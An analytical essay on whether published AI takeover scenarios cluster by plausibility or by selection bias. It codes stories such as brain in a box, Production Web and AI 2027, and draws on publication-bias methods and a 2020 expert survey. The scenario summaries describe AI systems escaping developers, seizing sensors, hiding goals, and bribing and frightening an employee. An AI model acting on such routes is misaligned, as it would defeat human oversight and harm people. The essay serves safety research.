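# Testing whether AI takeover scenarios cluster because of plausibility or selection bias

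## The published takeover scenarios and where they cluster

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most important decisions about the future. It could happen without violence, for example if software ran the companies, the police and the ministries, and people could no longer change its goals. Nobody has seen a takeover, so researchers who want to discuss one concretely write scenarios, which describe how events could lead from roughly the present day to humans losing control. Safety researchers use these scenarios to choose problems to work on, and policy institutes use them to test plans.

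Every published takeover scenario rests on assumptions, such as how quickly AI improves. Some combinations of assumptions recur often, while others hardly appear. The missing scenarios may be unlikely, or perhaps nobody had a reason to write about them.

### Three variables

The published scenarios differ mostly in takeoff speed, the number of AI systems involved, and how those systems acquire the wrong goals.

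Takeoff speed is how suddenly or gradually AI capabilities grow before the takeover. In a fast takeoff, a laboratory might go from a mediocre programming assistant to a system better than humans at everything within weeks. In a slow takeoff, firms might hand one more kind of job to slightly better software every few months for fifteen years.

A takeover by a single AI system is unipolar, for example if one system escapes from its developer and defeats all opposition. A takeover involving many systems is multipolar, for example if thousands of trading, logistics and management systems jointly squeeze people out of the economy.

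Misalignment means that an AI system has goals its makers did not want. In outer misalignment, the training objective rewards the wrong thing. For example, a policing system trained to reduce reported crime might learn to stop people from reporting it. In inner misalignment, the system acquires goals other than its training objective. If influence helps with nearly every task in training, a system might acquire influence as a goal in itself, and behave well only as long as good behavior is the best way to gain influence. The usual analogy is human evolution, since natural selection rewarded reproduction but produced humans who care about many other things.

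With two values for each variable, there are eight combinations. The scenario space is the set of all combinations of values for the chosen variables, and a cell is a single combination. A dense cell has many published stories, and a sparse cell has few or none.

### Seven stories written by 2021

Seven scenarios were prominent among safety researchers by 2021.

- Brain in a box, familiar from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: one system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world otherwise much like today's, and after that nobody can stop it. In one version it faithfully pursues a bad objective such as maximizing production. In the other it pursues some arbitrary goal it picked up in training.
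- Flash economy, by Andrew Critch: several systems become superintelligent over a few months and divide industry and territory between them. They maximize production until farmland, water and oxygen run short.
- Production Web, also by Critch: much the same thing happens over years, with no sudden jump.
- *What failure looks like*, part 1, by Paul Christiano: society delegates more and more to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Human influence drains away without any one moment of defeat, and some people may survive.
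- *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, also by Christiano: developers train systems to make the world look good to human judges, and the systems eventually find it easier to control the cameras and sensors than to improve the world.
- *What failure looks like*, part 2: the systems have learned to want influence and cooperate until a war, disaster or cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures from which humans cannot recover.
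- Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage, by Daniel Kokotajlo: progress is incremental and many systems are at work, but one of them buys more hardware, improves itself faster than the rest and ends up defeating everyone. Its misalignment could be of either kind.

Sorting these scenarios takes some interpretation because their writers did not follow a common template. The placement below counts brain in a box and soft takeoff twice because each has an outer and an inner version.

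| Takeoff | AI systems | Misalignment | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | One | Outer | Brain in a box (outer version) |
| Fast | One | Inner | Brain in a box (inner version) |
| Fast | Many | Outer | Flash economy |
| Fast | Many | Inner | None |
| Slow | One | Outer | Soft takeoff (outer version) |
| Slow | One | Inner | Soft takeoff (inner version) |
| Slow | Many | Outer | *What failure looks like*, part 1; *Another (outer) alignment failure story*; Production Web |
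| Slow | Many | Inner | *What failure looks like*, part 2 |

One cell holds three stories, six hold one each, and the cell for a fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned takeover is empty. On these three variables alone, the seven stories are no more clustered than chance would make them. If someone placed seven stories in eight cells at random, about three cells would stay empty on average, and some cell would hold three or more stories about 36 percent of the time. The seven are also a selection of well-known and distinct stories, so they may look more spread out than the literature they came from.

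The stories cluster much more strongly on two variables that the table leaves out. In all seven, the AI is highly agentic, meaning that it makes and carries out its own long-term plans, and generally capable rather than good at one narrow thing. Adding these two variables to the table gives 32 cells, and 25 of them are empty.

A non-agentic system is by definition worse than humans at planning for the future. It is therefore hard to see how one could take control of the future, which is a reason to expect few stories about such takeovers. Very few people have written about takeovers by systems that are agentic but narrow, such as one that is superhuman at breaking into computers and poor at most other things, though no equally simple argument rules them out.

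### Stories published since

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in 2025. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a detailed prediction of the next few years that leads to a decision point near the end of 2027, after which humanity may or may not die out. In the bad ending, the AI systems that have automated a company's research develop their own goals during training, so the misalignment is inner. The takeover is largely unipolar, although the American system makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart.

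The speed of *AI 2027* is harder to classify. AI capabilities rise within months, but each step follows from the one before as AI accelerates AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of takeover in CCF world* describes the same pattern, a continuous but fast takeoff, in an earlier forecast by Tom Davidson. *AI 2027* is fast if judged by elapsed time, but it may count as slow if a fast takeoff requires a break in the trend. It seems to fit slightly better in the fast, unipolar, inner cell.

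The story of Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), fits that cell more clearly. Sable is a single system with strange preferences its makers never asked for. It escapes from its company and secretly works against humanity.

Gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in January 2025, belongs at the other end of the table. In this slow, multipolar scenario, humanity loses control of the large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. The misalignment variable fits it badly, because people could lose control even if each AI system did roughly what its owner wanted. The scenario most resembles part 1 of *What failure looks like*, and grouping the two would put it in the cell that already had the most scenarios.

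Critch and Tsimerman sort omnicides, events that kill all or nearly all humans, by who intended the killing. They write one story for each of five categories: nobody, states, institutions, individuals, and AI itself. In the three stories where humans intend the killing, people use AI to fight or murder one another, so these are catastrophes but not takeovers. In the story where nobody intends it, robots win legal rights, become most of the workforce and the electorate, and let agriculture lapse because solar panels are more profitable than crops. This story is close to Production Web and goes in the same dense cell.

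Their story of intentional killing by AI differs from the others. A narrow social media system has acquired a human-like wish to survive from being trained to imitate people. It bribes and frightens an employee into handing over the code of a much more general system, and the two systems then announce that they control the internet. This is an inner-misaligned takeover by more than one system, and the social media system's abilities increase abruptly. The story comes closer than any of the others to the empty cell, though two allied systems are barely multipolar and general AI already exists before the abrupt increase. A narrow system also leads the takeover, at least at first.

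The five scenarios in *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, mostly fall outside the table. Their two main variables are whether AI research automates itself and accelerates or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. These actors are companies and states, so centralized development is not the same as a unipolar takeover. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and stays a useful tool, and the worse of the two endings is a wave of cybercrime. In Big AI, a few companies gather enormous power, but humans keep control of it. The set also includes an intelligence explosion, which would fall in the fast half of the table, but neither main variable is about misalignment.

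Most of the newer takeover stories fall in cells that already had stories. The fast, unipolar, inner cell now has three, if *AI 2027* belongs there, and the slow, multipolar, outer cell has five. Kokotajlo's older story is still the only one about a slow takeover by a single system, unless *AI 2027* belongs there instead. The stories now look more clustered than the original seven did, but that depends on a few disputable placements.

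### Has anyone counted properly?

Nobody appears to have coded a large set of takeover scenarios for speed, number of systems and type of misalignment. The closest work is *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a review from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) went through 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept the passages that gave a detailed causal account and fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, which left 40 scenarios. They then kept only those whose outcome was concrete enough to put a price on, which left 12.

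Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 scenarios by severity, meaning how many people the event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Eight fell in a middle range of large but containable disasters, and the other four were human extinction. They used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so the plot is cruder than it looks.

Their filters also affected the result. They excluded human disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain, so stories like Kulveit's could not have appeared on the plot, however many had been written. Extinction is easy to quantify, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated its share. They grouped the scenarios by outcome because each usually involved several cascading mechanisms, which they found largely impossible to separate consistently. Anyone coding the same texts for the three variables used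 here would face the same difficulty, which may be part of the reason nobody has done it.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read more closely, but with other questions in mind. They started with 233 database records and ended with 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and at least two of the three read each paper against a coding sheet. They recorded how the papers define AI, how they handle time and probability, and which material and social conditions they mention, but not takeoff speed or the number of AI systems. Their corpus also leaves out most of the takeover scenarios at issue, since Christiano, Critch and Kokotajlo published theirs as blog posts. Still, they have released the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), so another team could code the same papers for different variables.

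Other collections are smaller or contain something other than stories. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by a team at DeepMind, covers a set of threat models, which are accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe. It groups them by technical cause and by the path to disaster. At least five fall into one group, in which flawed rewards and badly generalizing goals together produce a system that seeks power. So these threat models also cluster, but on different variables. The later *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* objects that the technical causes needed finer distinctions, which suggests that two people coding the same stories will not always agree.

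AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* compares another hand-picked list, which includes papers, blog posts and shared documents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, which is large enough for statistics. However, its entries are individual risks, which may have no plot to code.

Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 34 possible AI futures, eight of them routes to a takeover, and presents it as a discovery that most of the scenarios on the map involve giving up control. But that proportion depends on which 34 futures Globaia chose to include. The clustering in the table above also depends on the choice of scenarios, though less obviously. Everything known about how takeover scenarios cluster comes from small, hand-picked sets.

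### Two explanations for the gaps

On the plausibility explanation, some cells are sparse because the takeovers in them are unlikely or incoherent. Fast, multipolar takeovers, for example, get little coverage. A sudden jump in capabilities tends to give the first project a lead that rivals have no time to close, so a fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely. To avoid this in the flash economy, Critch has to assume that the breakthrough spreads between developers within months. Writers who think this through may find that their assumptions conflict, and so drop the story.

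The social explanation is that sparse cells are sparse because of who writes scenarios, for whom and under what conventions. On this view, cells differ in their writing rate, meaning how readily a scenario of a given kind gets written and published, apart from how likely it is. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes a school of futurism around the funder Open Philanthropy, in which people hand over the economy to millions of AI assistants, from a school around Yudkowsky, in which one superintelligence quickly takes over. A takeover that fits neither school has no obvious group to write about it. A scenario's purpose also affects what gets written. Critch and Tsimerman wrote theirs to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, which favors stories that a newcomer can follow. The Centre for Future Generations states that it chose its futures "not only for plausibility" but also to be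 diverse and to provoke thought.

Bareis and colleagues make a much stronger version of the argument. They argue that drama and the interests of powerful technology companies shaped the whole literature, and that almost none of the 81 papers takes account of the chips, money and institutions that AI depends on. Their evidence for this omission is better than their evidence for the motive, because they found the omission by reading the papers but only inferred the reasons for it.

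A gap can also exist because the missing scenario would be too similar to a published one. In a fast takeover, it may make little practical difference whether the systems are outer or inner misaligned, since they seize control either way. A fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned story might then differ from the flash economy by only about a paragraph, and nobody would bother to write it. The gap would then come from a low writing rate, which counts as a social explanation in the sense used here, but it would not point to a neglected danger.

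Both explanations can be true, even of the same cell. Stix and colleagues offer one of each for the shortage of extinction scenarios in their review. They say such stories are hard to tell clearly because so much in them is unknown, and that there may not be many ways for events to end in extinction.

If the published scenarios cluster because they are the most plausible, researchers can reasonably concentrate on the dense cells, but if the clustering has social causes, that focus leaves some dangers unaddressed. Critch and Tsimerman note that different routes to omnicide call for different preventive measures, and the same is true of takeovers. For example, guarding one laboratory against the escape of one system does little to stop humans from gradually losing control of the economy over twenty years.

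*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, recommends that planners follow the practice in defense planning of working on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and short of preparation. A cell with few stories is probably short of preparation, since few people have thought about it. If it is also plausible, it should go near the top of the list, and if it is not, working on it takes effort away from likelier dangers. Planners can't tell which is the case from the number of stories in the cell.

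## Why counting stories cannot settle the question

Suppose that one cell of the scenario space holds 32 stories and another holds 8. Writers would have to be equally ready to write about both kinds of takeover for these counts to imply that the first kind is four times as likely.

The number of stories in a cell depends on the probability *p* that a takeover would be of that kind, if one happened, and on the writing rate *w*. A simple model multiplies them:

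expected number of stories in a cell = *k* × *p* × *w*

Here *k* depends on how many takeover stories people write overall and is the same for every cell. Dividing one cell's count by another's cancels *k*, so the ratio of the counts equals the ratio of the probabilities times the ratio of the writing rates. In the example that product is 4, which many different pairs of ratios would give.

| *p* of the dense cell | *p* of the sparse cell | Ratio of writing rates | Expected stories |
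|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 to 1 | 32 and 8 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 to 1 | 32 and 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 32 and 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 to 1 | 32 and 8 |

The top row shows the plausibility explanation alone, and the third row shows the social explanation alone. In the bottom row, the cell that few people write about is more likely. Collecting more stories does not help, because counts of 3,200 and 800 would fit the same four rows.

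The model is a simplification. A tree has to exist before a botanist can record it, but people can write about a takeover that could never happen, so *p* affects the count only through what writers believe. If many writers share a mistaken belief, that mistake is part of *w*, because it changes how much they write, not how likely the takeover is. The model also assumes that writers write about each takeover in proportion to its probability. If everyone wrote only about the most likely takeover, the counts would exaggerate how much more likely it is than the others.

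Stories can also change what people believe. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this good-story bias. If people's sense of what is realistic comes from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. In Bostrom's example, humankind suddenly going extinct without warning may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. A high writing rate can therefore raise the probability that readers assign to a scenario, which makes *p* and *w* harder to separate.

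### Chance and copying

Some cells could also fill up and others stay empty by luck, even if every cell had the same probability and writing rate. But if the stories are independent, luck is unlikely to produce a large imbalance. With eight equally likely cells, each story misses a given cell with probability 7/8, so the chance that all 40 stories miss it is (7/8)^40, or about 0.5 percent. With two equally likely cells, a split as uneven as 32 to 8 would occur about once in 5,500 tries.

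But writers read each other. Critch wrote both the flash economy and Production Web, and Kokotajlo's soft takeoff begins much like *What failure looks like*. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of dependence, which they call the design effect. If *r* is the correlation between any two of *n* stories, the stories carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

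independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for yes-or-no variables, such as whether a story falls in a given cell. Positive correlation makes the average of the *n* variables more variable, by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, and dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent variables whose average would vary as much. If the correlation is 0, all *n* stories count. If it is 1, every story is a copy and together they count as one.

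With 40 stories and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 12.7, so the 40 stories are equivalent to about 3 independent ones. The chance that a given cell stays empty then rises from 0.5 percent to about 66 percent.

The 66 percent is only a rule of thumb, because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance that a cell stays empty. An explicit model of copying puts that chance at about 39 percent, so on average about three of the eight cells would be empty. In this model, each writer either picks a cell at random or copies the cell of a randomly chosen earlier story, and the chance of copying is *m*/(*m* + 2.33) when *m* stories already exist. The second writer copies 30 percent of the time and the fortieth about 94 percent of the time, and the correlation between any two stories is 0.3. Only about seven of the 40 stories have cells picked at random rather than copied.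 With two cells instead of eight, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 8 happens about 40 percent of the time.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for takeover stories, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but it is not an extreme value. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 between the errors of 21 AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Takeover writers also fall into schools, such as those around Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky, and another story from the same school probably adds less evidence than one from outside. Human experts can have correlated errors too. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) argues that a well-known set of climate models most likely understates the uncertainty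 about future climate, because the groups that built them had shared methods and results for years.

Copying is social behavior, but it is not the social explanation as defined here. If history ran again, the same cells would tend to fill up if writing rates differ between cells, but different cells might fill up if the cells start out equal and writers copy whichever stories happened to come early.

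### Finding a second source

To separate *p* from *w*, researchers need a second source of observations that depends on the same probabilities but whose writing rates differ in a known way. Suppose a source treats both cells alike. If it splits evenly between them, the two kinds of takeover are equally likely, and writers of published stories must favor the dense cell four to one. If it splits 32 to 8 again, the difference in probability explains the whole gap. A source known to favor the dense cell two to one would also work, because researchers could correct for it. Another batch of blog posts by the same people would not help, however large, because it would have the same unknown writing rates. An expert survey is one candidate, since respondents give a probability for each scenario on the list whether or not they would write about it.

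Other fields have worked on the same problem for decades. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines publication bias in science as a study's chance of reaching the literature depending on its result. Andrews and Kasy (2017) measure this bias in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*. They use replications as the second source, in which researchers repeat a published experiment on new participants.

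Their method relies on the symmetry between an original experiment and a replication of the same size, which are interchangeable when publication is not selective. Suppose that, among pairs in which only one study found a statistically significant effect, it was the original in 100 pairs and the replication in another 100. If journals publish every significant original but only one in ten nonsignificant originals, readers see 100 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second. The imbalance shows that journals are ten times as likely to publish a significant result as a nonsignificant one. The method gives only relative publication rates, but the scenario question requires nothing more.

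Andrews and Kasy estimated from 18 laboratory experiments in economics that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The estimate is imprecise, but they could firmly reject the idea that journals treat both alike. It also reflects the replicators' choice of the most important significant finding in each paper. After Andrews and Kasy corrected for the estimated selection, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero effect, up from 2.

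The method fails if the replications are also selected, for example if researchers publish them only when they debunk the original. A second source about takeovers must also be free of such selection. If someone gathers opinions to prove that a category with few stories is neglected, and leaves out those that suggest otherwise, the collection has its own selection bias.

Andrews and Kasy also tried correcting the published record using only the original studies, and got a similar answer for the economics experiments. But their method depends on knowing how much the results of a study of a given size vary by chance, and on large and small studies measuring similar effects. Nothing comparable is known about takeover stories. Even where the statistics are available, this kind of correction can fail. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes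 a comparison covering 15 topics in psychology, in which the average effect in the published studies was nearly three times the effect in large replications. Three standard corrections, all calculated from the published studies, did not meaningfully close the gap. The estimated size of the bias can also depend heavily on the method used, as it did in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026).

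Li and colleagues take another approach, which is to assume a degree of selection and see what follows. This can show how much bias it would take to overturn a conclusion. In the example of 32 and 8 stories, a writing ratio of 4 to 1 makes the two cells equally likely, and a higher ratio reverses their order. A ratio of 4 to 1 is within the range found in other fields. Besides the factor of 30 in economics experiments, Andrews and Kasy found a factor of about 3 in minimum wage studies, in favor of those that found significant job losses, though neither figure measures the ratio for takeover stories.

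### Where a species lives and where people looked

Ecologists face a version of this problem that is closer to the scenario question. Many records of plants and animals come from museum collections and chance sightings, so the number of records in a place depends on both how common the species is and how many people go there and look. Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, studied 36 species of eucalypts and close relatives in southeastern Australia. If the trees were twice as common and people were half as likely to record each one, the records would look the same. They estimated that people had recorded about 3 in 1,000 trees near Sydney, but only about 3 in 10 million in the most rugged inland areas.

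Fithian and colleagues separated the two factors by adding planned surveys of 32,612 sites, where botanists had recorded which species were present and which were absent. Visiting more sites near a city matters little in these surveys, because surveyors record more absences there too. For one species, *Eucalyptus punctata*, the sightings clustered around Sydney and the coast, but the corrected map showed many more trees in the hinterland to the west.

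Published takeover stories rarely show which scenarios writers tried and abandoned. A writer who tries to make a fast, multipolar takeover work and gives up usually publishes nothing, so the published record looks the same as if nobody had tried. A good second source would record these failed attempts.

Fithian and colleagues also combined the records of all 36 species to identify and correct for the places people neglect, assuming that these are the same whichever tree people are looking for. This was not quite true, since *Eucalyptus punctata* still had too many coastal records after the correction, but the assumption improved their predictions anyway. A similar approach to takeover scenarios might look at what the same writers have published about other technologies whose outcomes are now known. It would work only if the writers' preferences carry over from one subject to the other.

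Plausibility and selection bias are hardest to tell apart when they favor the same scenarios. Most Australians in the region covered by the eucalypt data live near the coast, and the climate also changes with distance from the coast, so sightings alone can barely distinguish a tree that grows better in a coastal climate from one that people see more often. Similarly, writers probably prefer takeover scenarios that need few assumptions because they are easier to explain, but needing few assumptions may also make those scenarios more likely. The two factors can also work against each other. Observers in the eucalypt data made more effort to record rare species, and some writers surely prefer a takeover that nobody has described before.

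Sometimes no survey is available. Hefley (2013) argues in *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data* that records of sightings contain no information about the chance of detection, which has to come from other data. However, Mottier, Lang and colleagues (2026) show in *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* that sightings can separate abundance from the chance of observation if that chance varies from place to place and follows a curve of an assumed shape. In practice, this works poorly when people record only a small share of the animals. Simulated records from several years improved the estimates, mostly in the first five to ten years, but the overall levels of abundance and observation remained hard to estimate.

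Counts of takeover stories from different years could help in a similar way, if something changed the writing rates while the probabilities stayed the same. That is a strong assumption when the technology changes every few months, and nobody knows what shape a curve of writing rates should have.

### How much a test result should count

A second source rarely gives a conclusive answer, so we need to measure how strongly a result favors one explanation over the other. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Bostrom describes the underlying idea as working out what one would expect to observe under each hypothesis and comparing that with the actual observations.

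Suppose ten people who have never read a takeover story each describe one takeover, and they have no reason to prefer either of the two cells. Each description falls in the dense cell with probability 0.8 under the pure plausibility explanation and 0.5 under the pure social explanation.

| Descriptions in the dense cell | Probability if plausibility explains the gap | Probability if writing rates explain it | Likelihood ratio |
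|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 30% | 4.4% | 7 to 1 for plausibility |
| 7 of 10 | 20% | 12% | 1.7 to 1 for plausibility |
| 5 of 10 | 2.6% | 25% | 9 to 1 for writing rates |

Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and then saw eight of ten descriptions fall in the dense cell, should now assign the plausibility explanation a probability of about 87 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent should move to about 63 percent. The original count of 32 and 8 should not change anyone's probability, because both explanations lead to the same expected numbers and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1.

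Multiplying the ratios from several tests is valid only if the tests are independent. If the ten people had all seen the same films, and their answers had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as fewer than three independent people. As a rough guide, the ratio of 7 would shrink to about 1.7.

Researchers should also state both explanations precisely before seeing the result. Otherwise, a defender of the social explanation could fit any result by proposing new writing rates. An explanation that flexible gives no definite probability for the result, so there is no likelihood ratio to calculate.

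This test also does not distinguish the social explanation from copying. Under both, the two takeovers are equally likely, and people who have not read the stories should split about evenly. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each writer had read before writing.

### How the cells are cut

All these calculations depend on how the scenario space is divided. Forty independent stories spread over eight equally likely cells would almost always fill every cell. If each cell is split into four equally likely ones, the same 40 stories leave a given cell empty about 28 percent of the time, so about nine of the 32 cells will be empty by chance. Merging cells can remove gaps. If fast, multipolar takeovers with outer and inner misalignment count as one cell, the flash economy fills it and the gap in the original table disappears.

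Ecologists can divide the number of trees by the area of the land, but a scenario space has no natural unit of area. Treating the eight cells as equally likely is therefore a choice, and different variables would give a different set of equally likely cells. The three variables in the table are useful because they distinguish the seven well-known stories, so they tend to put those stories in different cells. Variables chosen without looking at the stories might have shown tighter clusters.

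It would help to fix the cells before counting, then repeat the count with several other reasonable divisions. A gap that appears in only one division probably isn't worth explaining.

### When both explanations are partly true

Probability and writing rate can each account for part of a gap. In the example, takeovers of the dense kind might be twice as likely as the others, and writers might also be twice as ready to describe them. The sparse cell would then have a probability of 33 percent. Relying on the counts alone would give 20 percent, which is too low, while attributing the whole gap to social causes would give 50 percent, which is too high.

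The mix of plausibility and selection bias can also differ between types of scenario. Plausibility explains the lack of stories about takeovers by non-agentic systems well, but not the shortage of stories about takeovers by narrow, agentic ones.

Even a good test may leave a range of possible answers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses the same difficulty with climate models. The historical record does not show which model is best, and one proposal is that policymakers should allow for the possibility that any of the credible models is correct. Planners could treat takeover scenarios the same way. If they think the writing ratio in the example is between 1 and 4, they should put the probability of the sparse cell between 20 and 50 percent. A test showing that the ratio is no higher than 2 would lower the top of the probability range to 33 percent.

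## Comparing the stories with expert probability surveys

Survey respondents can assign a 20 percent probability to an obscure takeover scenario as easily as to a famous one. If experts spread their probability across scenarios more evenly than writers spread their stories, the difference suggests selection bias. Plausibility becomes a more likely explanation if experts favor the same scenarios as writers.

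Under the *p* × *w* model, dividing a scenario's share of the stories by the probability experts give it yields a relative writing rate. These probabilities are experts' beliefs, which could be wrong, so a mismatch shows only that the stories do not reflect what the field believes.

### The 2020 survey

Only one survey fits this test closely. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organizations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents were to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity had died out or fallen permanently and drastically short of its potential. They then gave the probability that each of these scenarios was the one that had happened:

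- "Superintelligence": the brain-in-a-box takeover.
- *What failure looks like*, part 2: the takeover by influence-seeking systems.
- *What failure looks like*, part 1: the gradual loss of influence to systems with easily measured goals.
- War: advances in AI make a war between humans so much worse that it becomes an existential catastrophe.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.
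- Other scenarios.

The first three scenarios are takeovers. The answers are conditional probabilities, so they do not depend on how likely a respondent thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who put the overall risk at 1 percent and one who put it at 50 percent could divide that risk among the scenarios in the same proportions.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios, and 20 percent for the catch-all option. These medians total less than 100 percent because medians, unlike means, don't have to add up to 100. The means were 15 to 18 percent for the named scenarios and 25 percent for the catch-all.

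The averages are similar, but respondents disagreed a lot. At least one respondent gave 70 percent or more to each scenario, while 89 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least two scenarios and 64 percent did so for at least three. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5 percent and a quarter were at or above 20 percent. The average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points for that scenario and between 9 and 18 points for all six options. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

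The respondents were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (the certainty of betting on a fair die). With only about 75 widely scattered answers, each mean has a margin of sampling error of a few percentage points, so the difference between 15 and 18 percent is too small to read much into.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny in the literature than the other scenarios, although respondents on average thought it about as likely. On the face of it, this is what the social explanation predicts.

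### Comparing the survey with the stories

The three takeover scenarios in the survey roughly match cells in the scenario space, so their probabilities can be compared with the story counts from the first section. The mean probabilities come from a later analysis of the survey.

| Survey option | Mean probability | Closest cells | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 16% | Fast, one system, outer or inner | 3 |
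| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 16% | Slow, many systems, inner | 1 |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 18% | Slow, many systems, outer | 5 |

The stories are less evenly spread than the probabilities. Taken literally, the figures mean that, compared with a story like part 2, writers are about three times as ready to write one like "Superintelligence" and more than four times as ready to write one like part 1. But nine stories is a small sample. If they fell into the three rows at random, in proportion to the experts' probabilities, the middle row would get at most one story about one time in six.

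The table also does not show the extra scrutiny of "Superintelligence", because a list of distinct stories counts a scenario once however many people have discussed it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett described the amount of discussion from their own knowledge of the field. Nobody seems to have measured how much discussion there has been.

Timing may explain part of the contrast. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, whereas almost all the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. Respondents' beliefs had also changed, with 69 percent saying they now gave "Superintelligence" a lower probability than in their first year in the field. The older literature may therefore have matched the beliefs of its time, and a fairer test would compare each period's stories with a survey from the same period.

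Two scenarios with the same average probability can also end up with unequal numbers of stories without any social cause. Suppose nine experts put 30 percent on scenario A and 25 percent on scenario B, while a tenth puts 10 percent on A and 55 percent on B. Both scenarios average 28 percent. If each expert writes one story about the scenario they think is likelier, A gets nine stories and B gets one. Counting how many respondents ranked each scenario first would show whether something like this happened, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only a summary of their results.

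### What the catch-all option contains

The catch-all option bears more directly on the empty cells, because experts evidently believed in some dangers that nobody had written up publicly. This option had the highest median of the six. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up, and the rest had received less attention than the five named scenarios.

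It is less clear how much of the 25 percent belongs to those unwritten scenarios. Clarke and a co-author later noted that at least a few of the descriptions were explicitly variations on "Superintelligence" or on one of the two parts of *What failure looks like*. The three listed takeovers accounted for about 50 percent of the probability, and they estimated that including variations on them would bring the total to between 50 and 75 percent, probably closer to 50. On that estimate, at least half of the catch-all still belongs to other scenarios.

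That remainder may consist of many scenarios that are each unlikely. If it is 15 percent and covers ten scenarios, each gets 1.5 percent on average, about a tenth of what "Superintelligence" got. Writers who ignored all ten would be doing roughly what the plausibility explanation predicts. A large remainder shows that the list of published scenarios is incomplete, but not that any one missing scenario is likely.

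Some of the remainder may not involve takeovers. The survey covered catastrophes that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented the war. The survey team had meant to include such cases but agreed that the instructions did not make this clear.

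The catch-all has probably also shrunk since 2020. Critch's Production Web and Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* both appeared in 2021, and gradual disempowerment followed in 2025. If these match some of the respondents' unpublished descriptions, those stories were missing only because they had not been published yet. Comparing the respondents' comments with everything published since would test this without a new survey.

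### How a list changes the answers

People tend to underestimate whatever a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car not starting. One group saw six named causes, such as a weak battery or a faulty ignition system, and a branch for all other problems. On average, they attributed 7.8 percent of failures to that last branch.

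Another group saw the same tree with the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism removed. The first group had attributed 39 percent of failures to these three causes, so the second group should have given about 47 percent to "all other problems". They gave 14 percent, and most of the missing probability went to the causes still on the tree. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

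Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. People judge descriptions of events, and each description has some degree of support, *s*, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Breaking a description into its parts usually raises the total probability people assign to it, because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. One group attributed 58 percent of deaths to natural causes. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and the three estimates added up to 73 percent. The true figure was 92 percent.

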